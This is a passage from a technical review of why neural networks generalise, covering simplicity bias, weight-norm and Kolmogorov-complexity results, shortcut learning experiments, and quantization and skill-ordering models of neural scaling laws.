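A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both methods, and the two probabilities of a given function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. The average test error was slightly higher for SGD, at 1.88% against 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent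 network on film reviews.

This striking agreement may be easier to achieve than you would expect from the figure of $10^{30}$. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole function is close to the product of the probabilities for each of the 100 images. The two methods will therefore agree on functions whenever they agree on which images are hard.

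Another limitation is that most runs stopped as soon as the network got every training example right. On modular addition, the network has memorised its data by that point, but the trigonometric algorithm has yet to take over. Mingard and colleagues continued some runs for 64 more passes through the data and again found close agreement, but on the digit task rather than a task that groks. The agreement also cannot hold for Furman's pseudorandom functions. With enough examples, the Bayesian posterior would concentrate on such a function, but neither gradient descent nor actual random sampling could find it in any feasible time.

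If volume explains most of generalisation, networks found without gradients should generalise about as well as networks found by gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which the two kinds of network generalised equally often. The paper reports that this result holds with a different loss function but disappears when the network has an unusual architecture with no preference for simple functions. This is good evidence that gradients aren't necessary for generalisation, at least on problems small enough for a gradient-free search to succeed. It is weaker evidence about compact algorithms with many interlocking parts, which a random search would be very unlikely to find.

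### Changing the strength of the bias

A correlation between simplicity bias and good generalisation could have some third cause. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias to see whether generalisation changed with it. They used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. When the random weights of such a network are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias is weaker in this second regime, called the chaotic regime.

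The researchers again used Boolean functions of seven bits, training ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing them on the other 64. The initial weights were random, with a standard deviation of either 1 or 8. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit any training set of this size, so a learner that picked among them uniformly at random would do no better than chance. The networks with small initial weights generalised far better than those with large ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

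The chaotic networks still had a strong bias towards simplicity, with their simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function by the researchers' estimate. That wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity $K$. If $P(f)$ halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If $P(f)$ falls slightly more slowly, as $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability at each level grows as $2^{0.1K}$, and functions that are 100 bits more complex are collectively about a thousand times as likely.

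Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training from measurements on untrained networks. Their formula for the probability that a network trained on $m$ examples ends at a function of complexity $K$ is

$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(K)\,\bigl(1-\epsilon(K)\bigr)^m$$

where $P(K)$ is the probability that random weights give a function of that complexity, and $\epsilon(K)$ is the share of inputs that the best functions at that complexity get wrong. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits $m$ random training examples. The predictions matched the main features of what the researchers measured over 1,000 training runs, for both sizes of starting weights and for several targets and amounts of data.

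The same reasoning, applied to single functions, gives a rough idea of when a heuristic should beat the correct algorithm. Suppose $P(f)$ halves with each bit of complexity, and a rule is wrong on 5% of inputs. The rule fits 64 random training examples about 4% of the time, so it is still the more probable outcome if it is at least five bits simpler than the correct function. With 1,000 examples, it would have to be 74 bits simpler, while a rule that is wrong on only 1% of inputs would have to be just 15 bits simpler. More data therefore favours the exact algorithm, but slowly if the heuristic is nearly right. In the experiments, the networks with the stronger bias typically settled on functions simpler than the target. The preference for simplicity can thus lead a network away from the correct rule and produce harmful shortcuts.

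One weakness of the design is that larger starting weights change both the bias and the point where gradient descent begins. However, when Teney and colleagues started a network with a simplicity-biased architecture from weights that computed a complex function, training did not lead to a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture matters more than the function the network starts from.

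The evidence from larger tasks is less direct, because Mingard, Rees and colleagues could not calculate a predicted outcome for networks of that size. They did find that the test error of tanh networks rose with the size of the starting weights, as in the Boolean case, when they trained the networks on 1,000 images of digits or 5,000 of everyday objects. They use the bias only to explain why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, and they expect that much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training itself introduces.

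### Simplicity depends on the architecture

Teney and colleagues examined which parts of a network cause the bias. They filled untrained networks with random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways. The first was how well the pattern compresses, and the second was its frequency (how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes). The third was similar to the second but described the pattern with polynomials instead of waves. The three measures agreed closely.

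Networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Layer width made no difference. Among the standard components of transformers, residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, lowered complexity for every type of unit, and layer normalisation stopped complexity from rising with weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity.

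Teney and colleagues found a similar dependence in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. They drew random weights 1,000 times and let each version generate 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequences were relatively simple with the standard units, simpler still with ReLU units, and more complex with tanh or sine units. The bias thus depends on the network's design. They suggest that researchers settled on designs that favour simplicity partly because so many real tasks have simple patterns.

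The bias can work against a compact algorithm. In another experiment, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4. The program is equally short in all three cases, but with a smaller modulus the label switches more often as the sum grows, so the function has a higher frequency. ReLU networks generalised only with modulus 10. With 7 and 4, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with sine, tanh or Gaussian units generalised in all three cases once the researchers had adjusted the size of the networks' internal signals.

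ReLU networks seem to prefer functions that vary slowly with their inputs. These functions often have short programs but need not, and a short program is not enough to make a function easy for a ReLU network. How the network receives its input may matter too. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 113, each number was an arbitrary symbol, so there was no numerical scale along which the answer could vary quickly or slowly.

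### From small weights to short programs

The norm argument starts from Kolmogorov complexity itself. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks, which apply the same block of layers over and over and have a memory that can grow without limit. Such a network can run any computer program. The weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some fixed step $\delta$ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. For the squared norm that weight decay penalises, the theorem is

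$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The minimum is over all weight settings that compute $f$, and $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$. The $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ goes to infinity. A weight of the smallest non-zero size adds exactly 1 to the left-hand side. If the shortest program for a function is 1,000,000 bits long, $\log_2 K$ is about 20, so the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

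There are fewer weights than bits because each weight carries information in its position as well as its value. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. Recording each of the $N$ weights takes about $\log_2 N$ bits for its position and a few more for its value, so the list is about $N \log_2 N$ bits long. The other half turns a program into a network by using the positions of the non-zero entries in a large matrix to store the program, and adding a small set of weights that read the matrix and execute the program.

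But the figure of 50,000 is only a leading term. For a million-bit program, the matrix Musat constructs would have about 375,000 non-zero entries. A different matrix might need fewer, but the formula shouldn't be taken as an estimate for networks of practical size.

Musat also uses the theorem to show that, when the strength of weight decay suits the complexity of the task, the weights that minimise the penalised loss give nearly the shortest possible description of the data. The length of this description is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data once the model is known. In this idealised setting, weight decay therefore favours short programs.

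Most networks do not loop without limit, though. They have a fixed number of layers, so they must unroll any loop, with a separate set of weights for each repetition. A program that repeats one step a thousand times is barely longer than the step itself, but an unrolled version needs a thousand copies of it. For these networks, the natural measure of a function's complexity is Boolean circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the function when no gate can be reused over time. According to Musat, Jacot (2025) proved upper and lower bounds that tie the smallest weight norm of a residual network approximating a function to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates it. A short algorithm that takes many steps can therefore require a large circuit, and a set of shallow heuristics may require a smaller one. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and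 reads them back does loop in Musat's sense, so the limit on depth applies mainly to what it computes between one token and the next.

The theorem also concerns the best possible weights, and Musat stresses that it doesn't cover how training proceeds. Gradient descent may not reach the global optimum. For instance, when Varma and colleagues trained networks from scratch on small datasets, the networks missed solutions with lower loss.

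The norm result also doesn't provide the missing proof for the volume argument. Musat considered looped networks of growing size with independent random weights, and found that networks with small norms become vanishingly rare if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. Simple functions may still dominate in the first case, but the link between norm and program length doesn't establish that they do.

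### Functions and mechanisms

Like Kolmogorov complexity, $P(f)$ depends only on the function and not on how a network computes it, so a complete table of sums modulo 113 and the trigonometric algorithm both count towards the same probability. Even if gradient descent sampled functions exactly in proportion to $P(f)$, knowing $P(f)$ would not be enough to determine which of the two a trained network contained. That would require comparing the volumes of parameter space that the two implementations occupy, which is closer to what the learning coefficient of singular learning theory measures.

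The norm argument limits how the network can compute its answers, because the first half of Musat's proof applies to the network's actual weights. A network with a small norm is itself a short program, so it cannot store a long table of answers. But it may not contain anything as orderly as the trigonometric algorithm. The network that Musat constructs is a compressed program and an interpreter, and a researcher who examined its weights would see little more than an irregular pattern of zeros. The program could also consist of many separate rules. If the shortest description of a task is a long list of cases, the network with the smallest norm must encode an equivalent of that list.

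## When is the simplest solution a shortcut?

The arguments from volume and parameter norm predict that training tends towards simple functions, but the simplest function that does well on the training data may be a heuristic. For example, a model could tell white swans from bears by colour alone, which works on almost every photograph but fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape would nearly always be right, but it is much more complicated. Colour is a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reviews such shortcuts, with examples from computer vision, language processing and learning agents.

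### Networks that ignore the better feature

The swans and bears come from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, who built datasets to measure how strongly networks prefer simple features. In most of these datasets, each input is a list of 50 numbers, and each number predicts the label by itself. For the simple feature, a positive number means one class and a negative number means the other. For the complex features, the class alternates across five or seven bands as the number increases. A rule needs one threshold for the simple feature and six for a seven-band feature.

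Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. When every feature predicted the label perfectly, shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and examples to learn them.

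The researchers saw the same thing with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars, and ones with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these datasets the simple feature always predicts the label, so a network can ignore the other features without losing accuracy until the data changes. Shah and colleagues also tried a version where the simple feature is uninformative on 10% of examples, so that using it alone gives at most 95% accuracy, while every seven-band feature still predicts the label perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. A search over step sizes, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

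The networks' training accuracy was 98% or more, well above what the simple feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new inputs, so they seem to have combined a heuristic with memorisation. This is good evidence that SGD can settle on a heuristic even when the data would be enough to learn a perfect rule.

The evidence comes from artificial data, though. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies use semi-synthetic datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied real images, separating gradual changes in brightness, such as shading, from fine detail. Networks trained on tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces relied mostly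 on the gradual changes. Removing these from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%.

The networks in these experiments tended to use features whose label rarely changes as the input varies, much as ReLU networks did on the modular sums in *Neural Redshift*. This kind of simplicity differs from having a short description, because a program that checks seven regular bands is barely longer than one that checks a single threshold.

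### Predictivity and availability

A network can also come to rely on a feature for reasons unrelated to the complexity of the rule. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Each input in the paper's synthetic data mixes two features, a core feature and a shortcut, and the best rule for each is a simple threshold. The core feature indicates the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut is no more reliable, but it is amplified in the input.

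Some reliance on the shortcut is statistically justified, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more each network relied on it than was optimal. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth and was stronger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones.

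Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from the threshold, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% core feature once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation relies on several approximations and doesn't give the size of the effect, so real networks may not switch at 1.24.

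The same researchers then trained an 18-layer image classifier to tell land birds from water birds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when they made the background smaller or removed its colour.

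Availability further weakens the link between shortcuts and short descriptions, because amplifying a feature hardly changes the length of a program that uses it. A network may therefore learn a heuristic instead of an equally simple and more accurate rule because the heuristic's feature is more prominent in the input. Availability is harder to separate from predictive power outside purpose-built datasets. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label.

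### The price of a better rule

If a network does weigh simplicity against accuracy, the amount of training data should determine which matters more. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise using description length, the number of bits needed to describe a model and the labels of $N$ training examples, given their inputs. A label that the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so better predictions reduce the number of bits needed for the labels.

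No model can predict genuine randomness in the labels, and that part of the description is the same length for every model. Leaving it out, the expected cost of a model $p$ is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model, and $D(p)$ is the number of excess bits per example due to its imperfect predictions. Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave roughly as if they choose the model with the lowest total.

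Suppose a shortcut has a short description but predicts less well, while a robust rule, one that keeps working when conditions change, has a longer description but predicts better. They cost the same when

$$L_{\text{short}} + N D_{\text{short}} = L_{\text{robust}} + N D_{\text{robust}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives the crossover:

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{short}}}{D_{\text{short}} - D_{\text{robust}}}$$

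Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits to state and 0.10 excess bits per example, while the robust rule takes 2,000 bits to state and 0.01 excess bits per example. The robust rule takes 1,800 more bits to state but saves 0.09 bits per example, so the two total lengths are equal at $N^* = 1{,}800/0.09 = 20{,}000$ examples. The table adds a third option, listing the labels without a model, which takes one bit per label for a task with two equally common classes.

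| Training examples | Listing the labels | Shortcut | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 210 bits | 2,001 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 300 bits | 2,010 bits |
| 20,000 | 20,000 bits | 2,200 bits | 2,200 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 10,200 bits | 3,000 bits |

Below about 220 examples, the list is the shortest description, because storing so few answers takes fewer bits than storing any rule that would produce them. A preference for short descriptions can therefore be consistent with Varma and colleagues' finding that networks memorise when the dataset is below a critical size. Their argument is similar but uses parameter norm instead of bits.

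The crossover also depends heavily on how well the shortcut predicts. If the shortcut needed 0.02 extra bits per example instead of 0.10, the robust rule would be favoured only above 180,000 examples. The earlier calculation from Mingard, Rees and colleagues' formula also compares a fixed saving in bits with a loss that grows with each example.

### More data can favour either rule

Marty and colleagues tested the account with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with two hidden layers to classify whether a digit was at least 5. In one scenario, the shape of the digit always gave the correct label and the colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks with little training data relied on colour, and networks with more data relied on shape. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks switched to shape at a smaller dataset size, as the formula predicts.

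In the other scenario, training on more data moved the network away from the robust rule. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict only 85% of them. Each image belonged to one of two equally common environments, and the link between colour and label was reversed between them, so colour alone did not predict the label. The last column of pixels in each image contained one of 50 patterns that occurred only in that image's environment. A network that had learned all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

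Networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the patterns and colours with more data. Having more patterns to learn delayed the switch. The final solution has the lowest loss on the training distribution but would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns, and much of it is a list of 100 entries. More data therefore favours the model that predicts best, which may be neither the most robust nor the most compact.

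Across all the settings that Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed crossovers were close in value, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to the theory's candidate models, each of which uses a separate set of features. In most real tasks, many partly predictive features overlap, and a network may do best by blending them.

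The close match is weaker evidence about program length than it might seem. The researchers estimated $L(p)$ by training the same kind of network on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the excess bits the network needed before its predictions stopped improving, so a "simple" model is one that this network learns from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will use when both are present. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen solution has the shortest description in any sense independent of the network.

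### When a shortcut has nothing left to teach

Gradient descent may not find the better rule after learning the shortcut, even if the better rule has a lower total cost. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied this with small transformers that received five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to classify the largest number instead. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and tested the networks only on examples where it gave the wrong one. They counted a run as successful if the network got all 2,048 test examples right at any regular check during training.

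| Share of training data that fits the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

The larger networks did best when the shortcut was most reliable. Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, it answers 90% of the examples with high confidence. The loss on those examples is close to zero, so most of the gradient comes from the counterexamples. This is the opposite of gradient starvation, where a feature that already predicts the training labels leaves too little signal for the network to learn another. Chou and Hoang suggest that the single-layer networks remain stuck because the shortcut and the true rule compete for the same weights.

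The measurements fit this account but don't establish it, and Chou and Hoang describe them as correlational. When 90% of the training data fit the shortcut, the gradient from the counterexamples at the end of training was on average 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in the larger networks, and 8.8 times as large in the smaller ones. The ratio of 8.8 is weak evidence of saturation because the total gradients from the two groups must roughly cancel once training has settled. The other examples are nine times as numerous, so the average gradient from the counterexamples must be about nine times as large.

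Another possible explanation for the results is that the balanced data give gradient descent no partial rule to start from, because no group of fewer than five numbers, including the largest number alone, carries any information about the answer. When the shortcut is informative, a network can lower its loss by learning to tell whether one number is odd or even, which is also a step in computing the full rule. Chou and Hoang's measurements give this some support. In the larger networks, the attention output already carried a strong odd-or-even signal when the shortcut was at its peak, and that signal had grown only slightly by the time the networks generalised.

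Another of their tasks fits both explanations. The label was the sum modulo 3, and the shortcut was the first number modulo 3, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. None of the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded when the share of matching examples was at chance. About 90% succeeded when the share was 50%, and 93% when it was 15%. A feature that matches the label less often than chance is still informative, so it can both saturate and serve as a first step.

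The effect of depth is less consistent. On a version that paired the sum modulo 3 with the largest number as the shortcut, a single-layer network had the highest success rate, at 50%. Stronger weight decay did not make the general rule stable. With a decay of 0.4 on the odd-or-even task, 21 of the 30 larger networks reached full accuracy at some point, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the shortcut's accuracy.

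A network can also memorise counterexamples instead of learning a better rule from them. The networks trained on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset still made errors that perfectly predictive features could have corrected, yet they appear to have memorised the exceptions. Even when a network has learned all it can from a shortcut and a better rule would reduce its error, it still has to find that rule more easily than it can store the answers.

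### Tasks that need less simplicity bias

The strength of the bias depends on the architecture, so researchers can weaken it and see which tasks benefit. Teney, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by replacing ReLU with activation functions tuned to each dataset. (An activation function is the formula a unit applies to its input.) An inner loop trained a network from random weights with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to lower the loss on held-out data. They then measured each trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

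For image classification, tuned activation functions gave almost no improvement, and those that started from ReLU became smoothed versions of it. Tuning helped more when the network had to predict the same labels as numbers on a scale instead of choosing among classes, and there the more complex networks were also more accurate. Across 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Tuning the activation functions closed the gap. But the best level of complexity varied widely, and on some of these datasets ReLU networks were already close to the best.

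Teney and colleagues also used images that combined a digit with a photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with an activation function tuned for the photographs relied on them more, but longer training made it rely more on the digits again. The tuning also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so somebody had to know in advance which feature was the shortcut.

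A weaker simplicity bias doesn't always help when conditions change. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. After further training, models with a stronger bias towards simple functions did better on images from new conditions, while more complex models were better at resisting deliberately misleading changes to an image.

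The algorithmic tasks bear most directly on compact solutions. On addition modulo 27, networks with tuned activation functions generalised about ten times faster than ReLU networks, with almost no delay after fitting the training data. The tuned functions resemble sine waves, which suit the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking arises from a mismatch between the task and the network's inductive biases. A bias towards slowly varying functions can therefore delay the learning of a compact algorithm as well as favour a shortcut. The comparison somewhat favours the tuned networks, because the outer loop had built some of the structure of modular addition into their activation functions before the final network began training.

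## Does a network learn its skills one at a time?

The arguments from weight decay and simplicity compare complete solutions to a task. The case for accumulation starts from the order in which a network learns. If training keeps picking up whatever reduces the loss soonest, the network may end up with a long list of separate skills and never form a single algorithm. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give this picture a mathematical form. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their model makes three assumptions:

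- Many prediction problems break down into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. The loss depends only on which ones it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. More parameters or more data take a network further down the same list.
- The frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law, so a few come up constantly and a very large number come up rarely.

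### From frequency to loss

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequent, and suppose that each example needs only one of them. The share of examples that need quantum $k$ is then

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)}$$

where $a > 0$ sets how quickly the frequency falls, and the constant $\zeta(1+a)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that having the right quantum lowers the loss on an example by the same amount $\Delta$, whichever quantum it is. A network with the first $n$ quanta still incurs the extra loss $\Delta$ on every example that needs a later one. If $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network that has them all, the excess is

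$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{\zeta(1+a)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk = \frac{\Delta}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}\,n^{-a}$$

If frequency falls as $k^{-(1+a)}$, the excess loss therefore falls as $n^{-a}$.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta $n$ that a network can learn is proportional to its parameter count $N$, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-a}$. The loss falls more slowly with data, because each further quantum is rarer than the last. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it, a dataset of $D$ examples is enough to learn the quanta up to the one for which $D p_n = \tau$. So $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+a)}$, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-a/(1+a)}$. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent for training steps on fresh data by assuming that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its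 frequency.

Suppose $a = 0.5$ and each quantum requires 1,000 parameters and 100 examples to learn. A network with 100,000 parameters can hold 100 quanta. The hundredth comes up about once in 2,600 examples, so the network needs about 260,000 examples to learn it. The quanta it lacks account for nearly 8% of examples. Halving that share takes 400 quanta, which requires four times the parameters and eight times the data.

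Real language models improve far more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. If the quantization model is right, halving the excess loss at that exponent takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. The supply of rare skills still to learn would be practically endless, and a network could keep lowering its loss by learning more of them without ever reorganising what it has already learned. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the derivation to a joint law in which parameters and unique data together limit the number of skills.

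### Sudden steps in a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks, called multitask sparse parity, to show that the mechanism can work. Each input contains a code for one subtask, followed by 100 random bits. The answer is whether three of those bits, fixed for each subtask, contain an odd or even number of ones, and the network has to learn which three. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with $a = 0.4$.

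A small network's loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more parameters or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. The time to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$, so networks learned rare subtasks sooner than predicted. As a result, the loss fell as a power law in training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

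The experiment shows that many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but the researchers built in most of the model's assumptions by choosing the power law and making the subtasks separate. Parity, like Chou and Hoang's odd-or-even task on balanced data, also has no useful partial rule, so it leaves little room for gradual progress.

It's less obvious why a network should learn the subtasks separately when they all use the same weights. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, speculate that this happens because some skills are needed more often than others. Weights that help with a frequent skill change much faster than weights that help with a rare one, so the network has mostly learned the frequent skill before it starts on the rare one, and the two hardly interact.

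### Candidate quanta in language models

A smooth power law is weak evidence that language models learn skills one at a time, since theories without discrete skills also predict power laws. For instance, loss can follow a power law as a network approximates a smooth function more finely. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines this explanation with the one based on quanta.

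Michaud and colleagues therefore looked at the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of increasing size. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one particular size, as it would if the prediction depended on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as several quanta each helping a little. They acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual, and that some sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one training run per size. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, because if a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, almost any curve fits the hypothesis.

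They then tried to use the model's gradients to find the quanta. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and sorted them by gradient into 400 clusters. Many clusters were coherent. In one, the model used the same skill, continuing a numerical sequence, to predict different numbers. In most clusters the model predicted the same token each time, though usually for a consistent reason.

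The theory also predicts that cluster sizes, plotted from largest to smallest on logarithmic axes, should fall with a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That allows values of $a$ from about 0.04 to 0.44, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. They call the measurement quite imprecise and say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

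### Why skills queue

In the quantization model, a network learns all its skills at once, each at a speed set by its frequency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that learning was more sequential. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under the quantization model, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the more frequent task. They call this the Domino effect.

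Their Geometry model is one explanation. It represents each skill as a direction in weight space, and the network's level of skill as the distance its weights have moved in that direction. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each skill, weighted by the skill's frequency. If the directions are at right angles, plain gradient descent improves each skill independently, and a skill that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to learn.

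The result changes with sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to determine whether the weight goes up or down. The frequent skill has the larger gradient, so at first it sets the direction for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient fades, and the rarer skill then sets the direction of steps that are still full-sized. Adam, the adaptive optimiser in the parity experiment, behaves like a mixture of the two methods.

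The Domino model is the extreme case, in which skill frequencies are so unequal that the network learns strictly one skill at a time and spends equally long on each. Reaching the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long as reaching the first, whereas in the quantization model with $a = 0.5$ it takes 1,000 times as long. The excess loss falls with the number of training steps $S$ as $S^{-a}$ in the Domino model and as $S^{-a/(1+a)}$ in the quantization model. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity, the exponents for the best Adam settings tended to lie between the two predictions.

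Sequential learning is therefore poor evidence about how each skill works internally. In the Geometry model, a network can learn even unrelated skills one after another because they compete for the same weight updates. When there are more skills than weights, the skills' directions also have to overlap, and a more frequent skill may push the weights the wrong way for a rare one, leaving the network worse than random guessing at the rare skill.

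### Skills that build on other skills

Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when one skill could be useful for learning another. A network received 32 bits and had to compute the parity of the first two, of the next two, and of all four. All three tasks were equally frequent, and the network started to learn the third right after it had mastered the other two. This could have been only because a four-bit parity is harder, so the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four other bits, to which the two easier tasks were irrelevant. The network took much longer to learn this new task, so it must have been using the easier tasks in some way to learn the original one.

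On a related artificial task, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a network sometimes learns a narrow skill only if it is trained on a wide range of data. The wider data acts as a curriculum because it includes examples that reward the simpler skills on which the narrow one depends. They also found that a skill often doesn't occupy a cleanly separable set of a model's components, which fits poorly with the idea that a quantum is a module.

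The best evidence from full-sized language models comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They designed 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that chain simple operations, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then "WRITING". They tested ten models, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved roughly every 20 billion training tokens.

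Different models first exceeded a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task passed this threshold no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it passed before one of them, and in three cases before both.

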